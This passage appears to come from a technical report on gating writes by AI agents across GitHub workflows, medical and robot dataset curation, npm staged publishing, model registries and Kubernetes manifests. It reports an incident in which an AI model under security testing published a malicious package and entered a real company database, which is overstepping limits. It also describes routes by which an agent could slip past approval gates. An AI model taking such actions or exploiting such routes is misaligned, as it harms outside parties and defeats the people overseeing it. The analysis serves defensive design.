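According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, the executor also refuses, by default, code changes to files that control automation, dependencies or agents' instructions, including everything in the `.github` folder, where workflows are kept. An agent therefore can't raise its own limits by proposing an edit to its workflow, unless the workflow's author has relaxed the rule. New pull requests are drafts by default, and the agent can't override that setting.

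A workflow author can add human approval by assigning the write job to a protected environment, a GitHub setting that can hold a job until a designated reviewer approves it. Without this, nobody has to review a label, comment or closure before it takes effect.

The automatic checks deal mainly with the form, number and destination of writes. They can't verify that a bug report is a duplicate. An agent could post a polite, correctly formatted comment telling users that version 4.2 fixes a security flaw when it doesn't. The comment would pass the schema check, stay within the limits and contain nothing to sanitise.

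Prompt injection may still lead an agent to write plausible but inappropriate content within its configured limits, which GitHub lists as a residual risk. GitHub proposes monitoring, anomaly detection and periodic review, but the first two normally find a problem only after the write. Its specification rates the effectiveness of many protections as "high" or "medium", but these ratings are judgements rather than measured catch rates. An accidental error is at least as hard to stop as a planted one because it contains no suspicious text for a detector to find.

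### Merging a pull request can also close an issue

A workflow can close an issue without a `close-issue` request. When an issue starts a workflow and the agent proposes a code change, the executor adds a line such as "Fixes #412" to the pull request's description, unless the description already contains a closing phrase. The phrase makes GitHub close the issue when someone merges the pull request. According to GitHub, this is the default, and workflow authors can switch it off with `auto-close-issue: false`.

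The reviewer's approval then changes two live records, the code and the issue's status, though the review may have covered only the code. Suppose issue 412 reports that exports crash on Windows and Linux, and the agent fixes only the Windows crash. The reviewer finds the code correct and merges it. The issue closes, and developers who look only at open issues no longer see the Linux crash. GitHub suggests switching the default off for partial fixes and for work that needs several pull requests. Switching it off also makes sense wherever closing an issue is supposed to mean that someone has confirmed the repair.

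This route also avoids the checks on direct closures. The `required-labels` filter in the example applies to requests to close an issue, not to closures caused by a merge. An agent could write "Fixes #377" in its pull request description, and sanitisation permits references to other issues by default. The remaining safeguard is the reviewer, who has to notice that line as well as check the code.

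GitHub has fixed a similar gap in how the executor handles closures. Some closures go through a newer interface that can require review. Since 1 October 2026, the specification has forbidden the executor from retrying a rejected closure through the older interface, which would bypass that review. The executor may use the older interface only when the newer one appears to be unavailable.

### When manual approval is a bottleneck

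GitHub presents Safe Outputs as an alternative to three simpler policies. Banning all writes would limit agents to giving advice. Granting broad permissions would be convenient but too risky, and requiring manual approval would create bottlenecks and defeat the purpose of automation.

The argument about bottlenecks is strongest where checking a request takes about as long as doing the work. A maintainer has to read a report to confirm that it deserves the label `bug`, and could then add the label in a second or two. If a project receives 200 issues a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, approving labels takes 100 minutes a day. Most mistakes would matter less than that lost time, since anyone who notices a wrong label can change it. With the default target, each run can also affect only one issue.

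The case for skipping the check is much weaker where requests are rare or mistakes can do serious harm. Reviewing three proposed closures a day at two minutes each takes a maintainer six minutes, and may keep a security flaw from disappearing from the list of open work. Being able to undo a mistake isn't enough to justify skipping the check if nobody is likely to notice it. A wrongly closed issue is easy to reopen, but it no longer appears in the list where people would look. The case for human approval before release, or for another check at the moment of deployment, is stronger when effects spread quickly or can't be undone.

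GitHub's design partly reflects this, since it never merges automatically into the default branch and by default blocks changes to protected files. Workflow authors can make the same distinction. For example, one workflow could label issues without approval, while another could close them only after a reviewer approves its write job.

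## Staging labels in medical and robot datasets

GitHub's automatic checks can't determine whether an issue deserves the label an agent gives it. Researchers who combine medical datasets need a check on whether labels are justified, because one wrong entry about what a column means mislabels every patient in the file. In *Label Agreement Does Not Measure Authorization*, Sabbaghziarani, Baker and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline in which language models propose such entries and fixed rules decide whether the evidence supports them. They audited it on COBRE and FBIRN, two collections of brain scans and clinical data from people with schizophrenia and healthy controls.

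Different consortia collected the two datasets, and the tables use short, undocumented column names. A column called `Dx` holds diagnosis codes, with no record of whether 0 or 1 means schizophrenia. `CPZ` gives antipsychotic doses in chlorpromazine equivalents, but the unit is unverified. Researchers must map each file and column to a shared set of meanings before they can analyse the datasets together. The finished mapping is a live record, because it determines who counts as a patient in every later analysis.

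### From an undocumented column to a committed mapping

Ordinary programs with read-only access first extract facts from the source files. For the `Dx` column, they record its name and type, the number of missing values, the neighbouring columns and any entry in a data dictionary. They also check whether the clinical table lists people in the same order as the scans. They never assign a meaning to an undocumented code.

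A language model then arranges these facts on a form called an evidence card, which marks each fact as observed, documented or inferred. The model receives summaries, not individual patients' rows, and it isn't allowed to add facts. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues assume that the model follows this rule but don't verify that it does.

The model uses the card to produce a candidate artifact containing a label, the evidence for it, any unresolved issues and one of four actions: accept the mapping, repair a faulty one, abstain, or escalate the case to a person.

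A rule-based controller checks that each candidate mapping has the required fields and a permitted action, and that the decisive evidence is present and free of contradictions. If every check passes, the controller itself adds the mapping to the integration manifest, the list that later analysis relies on. Otherwise it creates an item for human review.

### The difference between a correct label and an authorised one

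Suppose the model proposes that 1 means schizophrenia in the `Dx` column. It could have guessed this from the common habit of coding patients as 1, or from the medication column, since people who take antipsychotics are more likely to be patients. The guess may well be correct, but it isn't authorised, because there is no record of what the codes mean, and only such a record would be decisive. An authorised mapping can also be wrong if the data dictionary contains an error. Safety claims need similar rules about which evidence can support them.

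To measure the two properties separately, the researchers assembled 230 decisions about real COBRE and FBIRN files, columns, values and identifiers. Each case included a proposal from an earlier step for the model to check. Two small open models, Gemma4 with 12 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 billion, worked through every case twice, once with the proposal hidden and once with it visible. The researchers compared each model's label and action with reference answers, and counted a candidate as unsafe if it tried to commit a mapping that the evidence didn't support.

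| Model and input | Label agreement | Action agreement | Unsafe candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4, proposal hidden | 0.857 | 0.409 | 0.378 |
| Gemma4, proposal visible | 0.870 | 0.830 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3, proposal hidden | 0.600 | 0.265 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3, proposal visible | 0.726 | 0.374 | 0.352 |

When Gemma4 was shown the proposal, its label agreement barely changed, but its action agreement doubled and its rate of unsafe candidates halved. A team monitoring only the labels would have missed nearly all of this improvement. Qwen3's labels improved more, but its unsafe rate rose from 20% to 35%. It also committed to an answer in 62% of cases, up from 41%, without becoming much better at judging when to commit. The researchers scored all candidates before the controller acted on them, so the unsafe rates count candidates the gate could still stop, not errors that reached the data.

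Some of Gemma4's improvement comes from the test's design. The model couldn't repair a faulty proposal when it was hidden, so it was bound to choose the wrong action in some of those cases. The comparison therefore only weakly supports the claim that showing models more context improves their judgement, though it is good evidence that a label score can stay flat while a model's behaviour changes a great deal.

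Another limitation is that no independent expert checked the reference answers. The researchers wrote a first set before running any model and expanded it with fixed rules, so a label that agrees with the answers is consistent with those rules but may still be wrong. A rule-based program agreed with 95% of the labels, partly because it had the same origins as the answers. The researchers also ran each model only once per condition, and much larger models are now available.

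### Complete output and changed evidence

The controller can act only on the information in the model's response. In another run, the researchers required each candidate to include a true-or-false field stating whether the earlier proposal matched the model's own label. All 230 responses from each model were valid JSON, a standard format for structured data, so a monitor that checked only for valid JSON would have passed them all. But Gemma4 omitted the new field from 23 responses and the label itself from 13, while Qwen3 omitted the field from 77 and the label from 45.

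The pipeline sends a candidate with a missing field to review instead of treating the missing value as "false". Developers can also require a model to fill in every field, but the model may then write "true" without having compared the labels, and the controller might accept a candidate that it would otherwise have sent to a person. Adding the field also raised Gemma4's unsafe rate from 19% to 28%, so asking a model for more information can change the decisions that information is supposed to document.

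A model may also give the right label without using the evidence. To detect this, the researchers made 58 pairs of artificial cases, with the two cases in each pair differing in one decisive piece of evidence. As a control, they included a fake agent that always repeated its first answer, which got every original case right but never both cases in a pair. The controller got both right in 55 pairs. The researchers didn't run Gemma4 or Qwen3 on the changed cases, so the test shows that the method works but not how either model responds to new evidence.

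### How a row-order error spreads to the results

Sabbaghziarani and colleagues also measured the effect of an error that gets through. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish patients from controls, using 157 rows from COBRE and 311 from FBIRN. Each row described how closely activity in different parts of a person's brain rose and fell together. They scored the classifier by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen control. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

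The researchers then shuffled half of the rows that link the clinical records to the scans, so that many scans were paired with another person's record. The AUC fell by 0.13 on COBRE and 0.26 on FBIRN, which is 57% and 81% of the distance between the original score and chance. That works out to a drop from about 0.73 to 0.60 on COBRE and from about 0.82 to 0.56 on FBIRN. Some of FBIRN's larger loss may not reflect lost information about schizophrenia, because its data come from seven sites and the shuffle also broke any link between site and diagnosis that the classifier had been using.

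None of the scores that the pipeline monitored could have revealed the problem, because the shuffle changes only which records are paired with which scans. Label agreement depends on whether the model identified `Dx` as the diagnosis column, and the shuffle leaves the diagnoses in that column. The model's output still parses and has the same fields. The extraction programs check row order, but none of the scores use the result, so an error that survives into the finished dataset goes unreported. The AUC falls, but a researcher who had never seen the undamaged data would probably conclude that these brain measurements predict schizophrenia poorly. A better gate would match people by identifier in the finished dataset, immediately before promotion.

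When the researchers reversed every diagnosis and retrained the classifier, its AUC stayed the same because the classifier had learned to call patients controls and the test labels were reversed too. A wrong guess about `Dx` would have the same effect, and any conclusion about how patients differ from controls would be backwards.

People make such mistakes too. In 2018 a trial with 240 patients reported that a support programme for chronic lung disease reduced hospital visits. According to the retraction notice quoted in FlowingData's *Study retracted after finding a mistaken recoding of the data* (2019), a computer program changed the codes for the two study groups from 1 and 2 to 0 and 1 and swapped the groups in the process. An analyst had run tests, but their output showed the codes without the groups' names. The corrected data showed harm. AJMC's *Journal Retracts, Republishes COPD Study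 After Authors Find Intervention Created Harm* (2019) reports that patients in the programme averaged 1.40 hospitalisations and emergency visits over six months, against 0.72 with usual care.

Row errors also reach publication. In *The tale of a transposition error*, Hibbs (2026) describes giving every cancer trial in a study the location of another trial two rows away. He found the mistake by chance two months after publication, when a trial labelled "UK- or US-based" turned out to list only sites in China. The mistake affected one secondary analysis, and correcting it did not change how that analysis was interpreted.

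The consequences were far worse at Duke University in the mid-2000s, where researchers published genetic signatures for choosing cancer drugs. *Reproducible Data Analysis With R in Laboratory Hematology* (Obstfeld, 2026) reports that their data had a probable row shift and inverted labels for patients who did and didn't respond to treatment. Clinical trials of the signatures began and later stopped, and journals retracted several papers. Because the researchers had worked by hand in spreadsheets, which kept no record of the steps, two outside statisticians needed more than 1,500 hours to reconstruct the analysis.

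### When the gate blocks a correct mapping

In the audit, the controller's one notable intervention on real data blocked an apparently correct mapping. Gemma4 proposed a meaning for COBRE's diagnosis codes, but the controller left the mapping unresolved, so the analysis had no diagnoses and could use none of COBRE's 157 rows. When the researchers bypassed the controller's gate, Gemma4's mapping matched their working diagnosis labels in all 157 rows.

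This looks like a large loss, but a decision about `Dx` covers the whole column, so a curator who finds the original codebook could restore all 157 rows with one approval. A wrong decision would reverse every diagnosis. A delay of a day or two is reasonable to avoid that, especially since the usual scores wouldn't reveal the reversal.

The block is harder to justify if no documentation exists. *When randomisation goes horribly wrong* recounts an anecdote about a clinical trial whose treatments were identified only by code. After changes of staff and systems, nobody knew which code stood for which treatment, and the researchers could no longer interpret the trial with confidence. If a dataset's codes were undocumented in the same way, a strict gate would exclude the rows permanently. An authorized person could instead accept weaker evidence, such as the medication column, and record that decision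 with the mapping.

The audit contains little evidence that the gate improves real data. The gate did well on the artificial pairs but prevented no known error in the real files. It also let the same diagnosis mapping through when Qwen3 proposed it. The source files were identical, so the different outcome presumably came from what each model wrote on its card or in its candidate. If so, a more confident model can pass the gate with no better evidence, and it would be safer for the controller to look up the codebook entry itself.

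### Admitting robot recordings to a training set

For robot recordings, the main decision is whether to include each one in the training data. Engineers often train a robot by demonstration. An operator guides it through a task, such as placing a red block on a blue one, while software records camera images and the robot's movements. A model called a policy learns to imitate the demonstrations and then controls the robot. If failed attempts get into the training data, the policy may learn to imitate them too.

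*RoboLineage* (2026) describes a system by Luo, Guo and colleagues in which agents review robot recordings and prepare the accepted ones for training. An operator first confirms a definition of the task, including its stages and what counts as success. During recording, one agent examines images from important moments, such as the gripper closing, and notes the stage and any risks. This agent can't admit a recording to the dataset, and its notes don't change the original recording.

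After the recording ends, a second agent reviews the evidence in separate packets, which cover the final state, the moments after it, the main transitions and the operator's notes. It checks the moments after the robot stops because a block can slide or a drawer can spring back. A third agent applies the admission rules. It excludes unsafe or corrupted recordings before it considers whether the task succeeded, so a confident visual judgement can't make up for missing data. Accepted recordings go on the training list, which the operator confirms before training begins. Useful failures go into a separate pool for diagnosis.

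Luo and colleagues tested the review on 500 recordings of 25 tasks. Two experts labelled the recordings independently, agreed on 98% of admission decisions and settled the rest by consensus. Their labels are a stronger reference than the rule-derived answers in the COBRE and FBIRN audit. The experts rejected 194 recordings, and the table shows the share of these that each method wrongly admitted. Every method used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

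| Review method | Rejected recordings wrongly admitted |
|---|---|
| The model judges sampled video frames directly | 16.0% |
| The same frames, with a fixed output format | 11.3% |
| Snapshots during recording only | 9.8% |
| Review after recording only | 7.2% |
| Full system | 2.1% |

The full system admitted 4 of the 194 bad recordings, compared with about 31 for the simplest method. It therefore caught about 98% of the bad recordings, up from 84%, without a better model. It also kept out 14 of the 306 recordings that the experts had accepted.

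The operators had little chance of catching the four errors because these were among the 296 recordings that the system had admitted as sound. The system sent 74 ambiguous recordings to operators, who changed 18 of its decisions. In one false acceptance, a stack of cubes looked stable in the final camera view but slid out of position after the robot let go. The system had no later images. Checking a random sample of admitted recordings would give people some chance of finding such cases, though tired reviewers also miss errors.

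The design also stores eligibility for training separately from the need for human review, so a recording of an ambiguous success can enter the training data while it is still waiting for inspection. To make review a requirement for training, a team would have to exclude these recordings until a person has approved them.

The system sent more recordings to human review when it used a weaker model. On a subset of 200 recordings, the full system with qwen3-vl-plus admitted 5% of the bad recordings and sent 25% of all recordings to review, compared with 2% and 13.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even with qwen3-vl-plus, the system admitted fewer bad recordings than the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which admitted 9% when it judged the video directly.

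### Time saved and harm not measured

The system cut operators' review time from 59 to 9 minutes per batch of 30 recordings, with about $11.60 in model fees. The resulting policies performed about as well as those from an expert-run process. For each of eight further tasks, experts and RoboLineage each chose 60 demonstrations from the same 100 recordings. Robots trained on the experts' selections succeeded in 93.1% of trials, compared with 92.7% for those trained on RoboLineage's.

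That comparison doesn't show how much harm a wrongly admitted recording does, because Luo and colleagues didn't train policies with and without the bad ones. Other work suggests that selection can matter a good deal. In *Quality over Quantity*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) developed a method that scores each demonstration by how much it helps a policy reproduce a small set of good examples. One test used 100 successful and 100 failed attempts to put a drink can in the right bin. The method filtered out failures, and policies trained on the remaining data performed better. But half of that dataset was failures, whereas RoboLineage's four errors made up just over 1% of the recordings it admitted.

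Successful demonstrations can also contain harmful data. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), many robots never left their starting position. Cutting the idle seconds from the beginning of the training recordings raised success for one type of policy from 2 of 40 trials to 34 of 70. Yet the policies' scores on held-out recordings looked slightly worse after the cut, although the two sets of held-out recordings weren't directly comparable. Testing on those recordings couldn't detect a robot that never starts, because the human demonstrator always moved. Admission rules that consider only whether the task succeeded would accept all of these demonstrations.

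### Tracing a bad label through a dataset lock

Some bad recordings will get through, so a team needs a way to find the policies trained on them. RoboLineage does this with a dataset lock, a file that fixes the contents of a training set before training begins. The lock lists the chosen recordings and the digests of the recordings, their reviews, the admission decisions and the task definition. It also identifies the software that converted the data for training. When training ends, RoboLineage creates a record for the new policy with the digest of its dataset lock, the version of the training code and the name of any earlier policy it was built from.

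Suppose an engineer discovers that recording 118, which the system admitted as a success, shows the cube stack that later slid. She searches the dataset locks for recording 118 and finds it in two of them. The policy records that contain the digests of those locks show which policies were trained on the recording, and the links between policies lead to any later versions built from them. Each policy's record also lists an earlier version that the team can return to. When she corrects the label, the system adds a record that replaces the old one without deleting it, so the team can still see which label applied when each policy was trained.

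This addresses part of the problem with photograph 20817, where someone had to find every detector trained on the wrong label. The structured records add only about 68 kilobytes to a recording that averages 73 megabytes. But the lock covers only training that goes through the system. If an engineer copies the folder and trains a policy elsewhere, no lock connects that policy to recording 118.

A digest shows only that the file is the same one the team used in training, so a locked label can still be wrong. RoboLineage keeps its records as ordinary files, and an agent that could rewrite both a lock and the policy record containing its digest could conceal a change, so the locks should be outside the agents' tool scope.

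Luo and colleagues evaluated the locks only as part of the whole system, so their results don't show how quickly or completely a team can trace an error. The experiments covered three combinations of robot and training method, mostly on tabletop tasks where success is visible on camera. They haven't tested the system with thousands of recordings, a scale at which they expect the review queue could become a bottleneck. The system serves a single lab or a small group of robots. Once a lab shares a policy, tracing it further would require other labs to recognise the recording identifiers and have a way to check the records.

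## Staged publishing on npm and approval in model registries

A robotics lab that shares a trained policy through a registry no longer decides which machines run it. Software packages spread the same way, but faster, because build servers often fetch new versions automatically.

npm is the default package manager for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser. A project's dependency list often accepts a range of versions, such as any 2.x release from 2.1 on, and npm normally installs the newest one in the range unless a lock file fixes an exact version. Someone who names no version gets the one that the package's `latest` tag points to, and npm moves that tag to each new release by default. A bad release of a popular package can therefore reach thousands of machines before anyone examines it, including machines that install it only because another package needs it.

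Provenance doesn't prevent malicious releases, because a provenance record can correctly name the workflow that built a package even if an attacker controlled that workflow. In August 2026, attackers published ten malicious versions of the developer tool OpenAPI React Query Codegen, all with valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company CloudSEK linked a September campaign to another compromised package with valid provenance.

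### From a staged version to an installable one

Many projects publish from an automated workflow. With direct publishing, the workflow's credential is enough to make a version installable. Staged publishing, generally available since May 2026, lets maintainers limit the workflow to uploading the finished package to a queue, where nobody can install it. A maintainer can then download the file, inspect it and approve it with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a one-time code. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* recommends that the maintainer do this from a trusted device.

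| Change | Who or what can cause it | Second factor |
|---|---|---|
| New version becomes staged | A permitted workflow, or anyone with a token that can write to the package | No |
| Staged version becomes installable | A maintainer with publish access | Yes |
| Staged version is removed | A maintainer with publish access | Yes |
| New version becomes installable without staging | A workflow or bypass token that may publish directly | No |
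| New version becomes installable without staging | A maintainer publishing by hand | Yes |

A bypass token is an access token that its owner has exempted from two-factor authentication. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) explains that npm also scans each new package for malware, usually within about five minutes, and then publishes it, holds it for manual review or blocks it. Maintainers can't approve a staged version until its scan has finished.

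According to npm's documentation, a workflow's short-lived token can't list, approve or reject staged packages. An agent running inside a release workflow can therefore propose a release but not publish it, provided the maintainers have also blocked the direct route in the fourth row.

That takes some work on older packages. npm lets a package have up to ten trusted publishing configurations, each naming a workflow that npm will accept packages from. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), a request succeeds if it matches one of them, so one configuration that permits direct publishing undoes the restrictions in the others. Configurations created since 3 September 2026 permit only staging unless a maintainer adds other permissions, but those from before 20 May still allow direct publishing.

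Tokens that bypass 2FA are another way to publish directly, which GitHub plans to end in January 2027 (GitHub, *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens*, 2026). Until then, a maintainer can set the package to refuse publishing tokens. This setting doesn't affect trusted publishing, which the maintainer has to restrict separately.

A workflow may also have permission to move tags, which is off by default. With it, an agent could point `latest` at an old version with a known security flaw. New users would then install that version, and nothing would appear in the queue for a maintainer to reject. An agent that only prepares releases doesn't need this permission.

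### Placeholders and batches

When someone stages a new package, npm publishes a placeholder under its name before approval, with the version number `0.0.0-stage`, but keeps the staged code hidden. An agent that can stage new packages could therefore claim names in the public registry without approval. This is far less harmful than releasing code, but other software finds packages by name, so organisations may want to check new names before an agent stages packages under them.

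When staged publishing launched, maintainers had to approve versions one at a time, and some who release many packages from one repository objected. npm is now gradually introducing batch approval on its website. A maintainer can select up to 100 versions, each from a different package, and approve them all with one confirmation and one second-factor challenge. The confirmation window lists each package's name and version, but the maintainer doesn't have to open any of the files.

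Inspecting 100 packages at two minutes each takes more than three hours, whereas approving them as a batch takes a few seconds. Batching saves only the effort of approving each package separately, not the time needed to inspect it. Batch approval may be reasonable if all 100 packages contain the same small change and a maintainer has already reviewed that change in the source code. A hundred separate prompts wouldn't necessarily make anyone read more. But a batch also makes it easy to overlook one package with an extra change.

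Batches can also leave a release half finished, because npm processes each version separately and doesn't undo the successes if others fail. Suppose a team approves `web-core` 5.0 together with `web-client` 5.0, which requires it. If only `web-client` succeeds, anyone who installs it gets an error because `web-core` 5.0 isn't available. The team can avoid this by approving `web-core` first and the packages that depend on it in a second batch.

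### Proof of presence and proof of reading

npm's command reference describes the second factor as "proof-of-presence", meaning that a human intervenes and authenticates during the action. It is good evidence that someone with the maintainer's login and second factor approved the release, but it isn't evidence that they read the package. The version history shows maintainers which versions somebody approved or rejected, and `approved` has the same meaning there whether the approver spent an hour on the file or never opened it.

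Merely requiring a person to be present to approve a release can stop an attack that relies on automated publishing. Shai-Hulud, a worm that has hit npm in several waves, spread by using stolen credentials to publish infected versions of its victims' packages. If those credentials could only stage a release, each infected version would have to wait for a maintainer's approval. A maintainer who finds an unplanned release in the queue has reason to be suspicious before reading any code.

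InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available* quotes security researcher Adnan Khan urging all npm publishers to turn the feature on, while a Reddit commenter called it "a reduction in spread rate". Both views are reasonable. The gate blocks a common attack route for packages that use it, but GitHub describes it as opt-in, so packages whose maintainers still publish directly are not protected. No catch rate is available for either the malware scan or the maintainers' reviews.

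Requiring a maintainer's presence helps much less when the harmful change arrives in a release the maintainer expects. Suppose an agent preparing version 2.4 follows an instruction planted in a bug report to add code that copies users' passwords. The maintainer, who has been waiting for 2.4, enters the one-time code and publishes it. Reading the repository might not reveal the problem, because the finished package in the queue can contain code that the repository doesn't. The maintainer would have to compare the staged package with the previous release or with a fresh build from reviewed source, and even then might miss the change.

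The second factor also has to be inaccessible to the agent. The approval command accepts a one-time code as an argument, so an agent that runs under the maintainer's login and can read codes from a password manager can approve its own release. npm warns that staged publishing doesn't by itself make an account more secure.

npm has no separate permission for approving releases, so even an approver who is certainly human may be the same person who staged the release. Verdaccio, software for running a private registry, offers such a permission in an experimental version. An administrator can let developers stage packages but allow only release managers to publish them, so developers can't approve their own submissions. Verdaccio's *Staged publishing* explains that without this split, staging is "a convenience, not a control." Its list of limitations, however, still describes staging and approving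 as the same permission, so administrators should test the split before relying on it.

### The package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded

These gates all protect packages from someone who doesn't control the publishing account. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes a 2026 incident in which an AI model had control of that account. The model, Claude Mythos 5, had to break into a fictional company during a security test and retrieve a piece of secret information. According to the prompt, it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

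The model found a document indicating that one of the fictional company's users regularly installed a Python package that didn't exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It registered a PyPI account and published three versions of a malicious package under that name. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. One of them exposed its credentials, and the model used these to enter the company's live database. PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour.

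Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) initially attributed the model's actions largely to its belief that it was in a simulation. The later assessment concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased and its actions reckless. When researchers replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model mentioned that possibility more often but was about as likely to go ahead as before. For the most part, it stopped only when a message stated outright that the system was live.

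Anthropic also tested inserting a reminder to leave systems outside the task alone. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns after reading it. This is further evidence against relying on instructions to limit writes, though the model had been told to attack something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to released models.

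Requiring approval from the publishing account wouldn't have prevented the upload. Even if PyPI had offered npm's staging system, the model would have been the package's only maintainer, so it could have set up its own second factor and approved the package, or published directly. Staging keeps an agent from misusing somebody else's package, but not from opening an account and publishing a new one.

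Controls outside the account could have helped, most directly the network restriction that Anthropic thought it had. Companies can apply the same idea to ordinary work by letting agents connect only to a private registry, where the company decides who may publish. The public registry can scan packages before release, as npm now does. PyPI removed this package quickly, but that doesn't show that a scan before release would have detected it.

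Users can also wait before installing new releases. The package manager pnpm delays installing very recent releases by default, according to InfoQ. A one-day delay would have lasted longer than the hour this package was available. Security companies would still need to isolate their systems, because they would install new packages at once to examine them.

### Approval status in two model registries

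npm always requires a second factor for approval but lets the same person stage and approve. In the model registries of two widely used products, Databricks and Amazon's SageMaker, administrators can reserve approval for a particular role, but neither product requires the approver to be a person.

| | SageMaker | Databricks |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the approval | A status field on the model version | A tag on the model version |
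| Who can set it | Any account or program with permission to update the version | Any account or program with permission to apply the tag |
| What checks it | SageMaker, when someone deploys a registered version | One step in a deployment job |
| Separate approver | If the administrator restricts the permission | If the administrator restricts the tag |

In SageMaker, a model version's status is `PendingManualApproval`, `Approved` or `Rejected`. AWS's *CreateModelPackage* specifies that a versioned model must be `Approved` before anyone can deploy it. Either a person or a program can set the status, and AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model* suggests a program that sets it according to the model's evaluation results. `Approved` may therefore mean that an engineer examined the model or only that its score exceeded a threshold.

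The request that registers a new model version can also set its approval status, so an agent that can register models may be able to register one that is already approved. To prevent this, developers can give the agent a tool that always sets the status to `PendingManualApproval`, and no other way to call SageMaker.

Changing the status can also start a deployment. In AWS's project templates, approving a version automatically deploys it to production, and rejecting an approved version deploys the most recent version that is still approved. Letting an agent reject models is therefore not always safe, because a wrong rejection could replace a good model in production with an older, worse one.

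The approval requirement doesn't cover unversioned models, which are outside the registry's model groups and have no approval status. An agent that can access a model's files and has permission to deploy could avoid the check by packaging the files as an unversioned model. The administrator has to restrict that route separately, just as npm's maintainers have to restrict direct publishing.

For organisations that want separate roles, AWS's *Set up Staging Construct Examples* provides sample policies in which data scientists submit a model, quality specialists approve it for testing and a lead engineer approves it for production. The policy descriptions call one stage "QA", but the code calls it "Staging". The policies also restrict only the model's lifecycle stage, while deployment depends on a separate field, the approval status. As written, they might let a data scientist mark a model as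 approved for development and set its approval status in the same request.

In another example, from AWS's *Deploy a Model from the Registry with Python*, a team that trains models shares them with a team that deploys them. The deploying team's account has permission both to deploy a model version and to change its status, so that team could approve its own deployments. An organisation that wants an independent approver should remove the account's permission to change the status.

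Databricks puts the approval check in a deployment job, a series of steps that starts whenever someone registers a new model version. A typical job evaluates the model, checks for approval and deploys it. The first run always fails at the approval step because the version has no approval tag. Databricks' *MLflow 3 deployment jobs* describes how an approver then reviews the evaluation results and clicks a button, which adds the tag and resumes the job. The approval feature is still experimental.

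The sample code in Databricks' *approval* notebook checks only whether the tag's value is "approved". It doesn't check who added the tag, so the protection depends on who has permission to add it. With a governed tag, an administrator can deny the model's owner that permission so that someone else must approve the model, or require separate approvals from the legal and security teams. But the tag can block deployment only through a job that checks it. Someone who can edit the job could delete the approval step, and someone who can deploy models another way could bypass the job.

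By default, the job runs with the model owner's credentials, and Databricks warns that anyone allowed to register a version can run arbitrary code as part of it. An agent that can only register models could therefore gain the owner's permissions. If the owner can apply the approval tag, code that runs during the evaluation step could approve the model before a person has seen the results. Databricks recommends running the job under a separate account with minimal permissions. To keep approval independent, that account must not be able to apply the approval tag.

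## Tying the approval of a deployment manifest to the exact change

An approved package or model still has to reach the servers that will run it, often through an edit to a deployment manifest. A reviewer approves the text of that edit, but the result may differ from what they expected, because the text can refer to something that changes later or have an effect it doesn't show.

### From an edited file to a running system

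Kubernetes is a widely used system for running software on a group of servers, called a cluster. It starts each program from a container image, a package that holds the program and the files it needs. Suppose an online shop keeps a manifest for its checkout service in a code repository. The relevant lines are:

```yaml
kind: Deployment
metadata:
  name: checkout
spec:
  replicas: 3
  template:
    spec:
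      containers:
        - name: checkout
          image: registry.example/shop/checkout:2.4
```

The manifest specifies three copies of the program, all from the image tagged 2.4. To release version 2.5, an agent edits the last line on a separate branch and opens a pull request, which is the candidate artifact. A reviewer reads the changed line and merges the pull request into the live manifest. A synchronisation program then detects that the cluster no longer matches the manifest and instructs Kubernetes to correct the difference. This program is the executor, so the agent needs no credential for the cluster.

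According to Kubernetes' documentation, once the cluster has confirmed the caller's identity and permissions, admission controllers inspect each request to change something. Mutating controllers run first and may alter the request. Validating controllers then accept or reject the result, and a single rejection stops the request.

### When an approved tag points to different software

A reviewer tests the image tagged 2.5 and approves the pull request at 10:00. At 11:00, an attacker with a stolen password or a colleague who has rebuilt the program uploads a different image to the registry and moves the tag to it. When synchronisation starts at 11:05, the servers fetch the new image, which the reviewer hasn't approved, even though the manifest is unchanged.

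If someone points the tag at a different image after the release, the three running copies are unaffected at first. But if a server fails and Kubernetes starts a replacement copy on another server, that server may fetch the new image, and the shop would then be running two different programs under one version number.

In March 2026 attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner that many projects run in their build workflows, by redirecting tags to malicious code. These tags marked versions of code in a repository rather than container images, but both kinds can be redirected. Coopersmith (2026), in *Trivy github actions repo compromised, infostealer added*, cites a count of 75 out of 76 tags redirected, while the Eclipse Foundation's *Stop trusting mutable references* gives 76 out of 77. The malicious code ran first and then let the scan proceed normally, so the affected workflows looked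 fine.

The remedy is to replace the tag with the image's digest, shortened here:

```yaml
image: registry.example/shop/checkout@sha256:7d1f…c09a
```

The Kubernetes documentation notes that a tag can be moved to a different image, whereas a digest always identifies the same one. Google Cloud's *Using container image digests in Kubernetes manifests* confirms that a digest can be used wherever a manifest specifies a container's image. When a manifest uses digests, running different software requires changing the manifest, and so a new review. Reviewers can't tell from a digest what an image contains, so the pull request should also show which source code and build produced it.

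Some teams keep the tag in the manifest and let an admission controller, such as Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller* or Kyverno, look up the digest. Later restarts then use the image the cluster admitted. In the example, however, the controller would look up the tag at 11:05 and pin the wrong image. Both tools also check image signatures, but this would keep out only an attacker's unsigned image, not the colleague's rebuild, which the company's own build system may have signed. To protect the review, the manifest has to contain the digest before the reviewer sees it.

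### When a rename deletes a database

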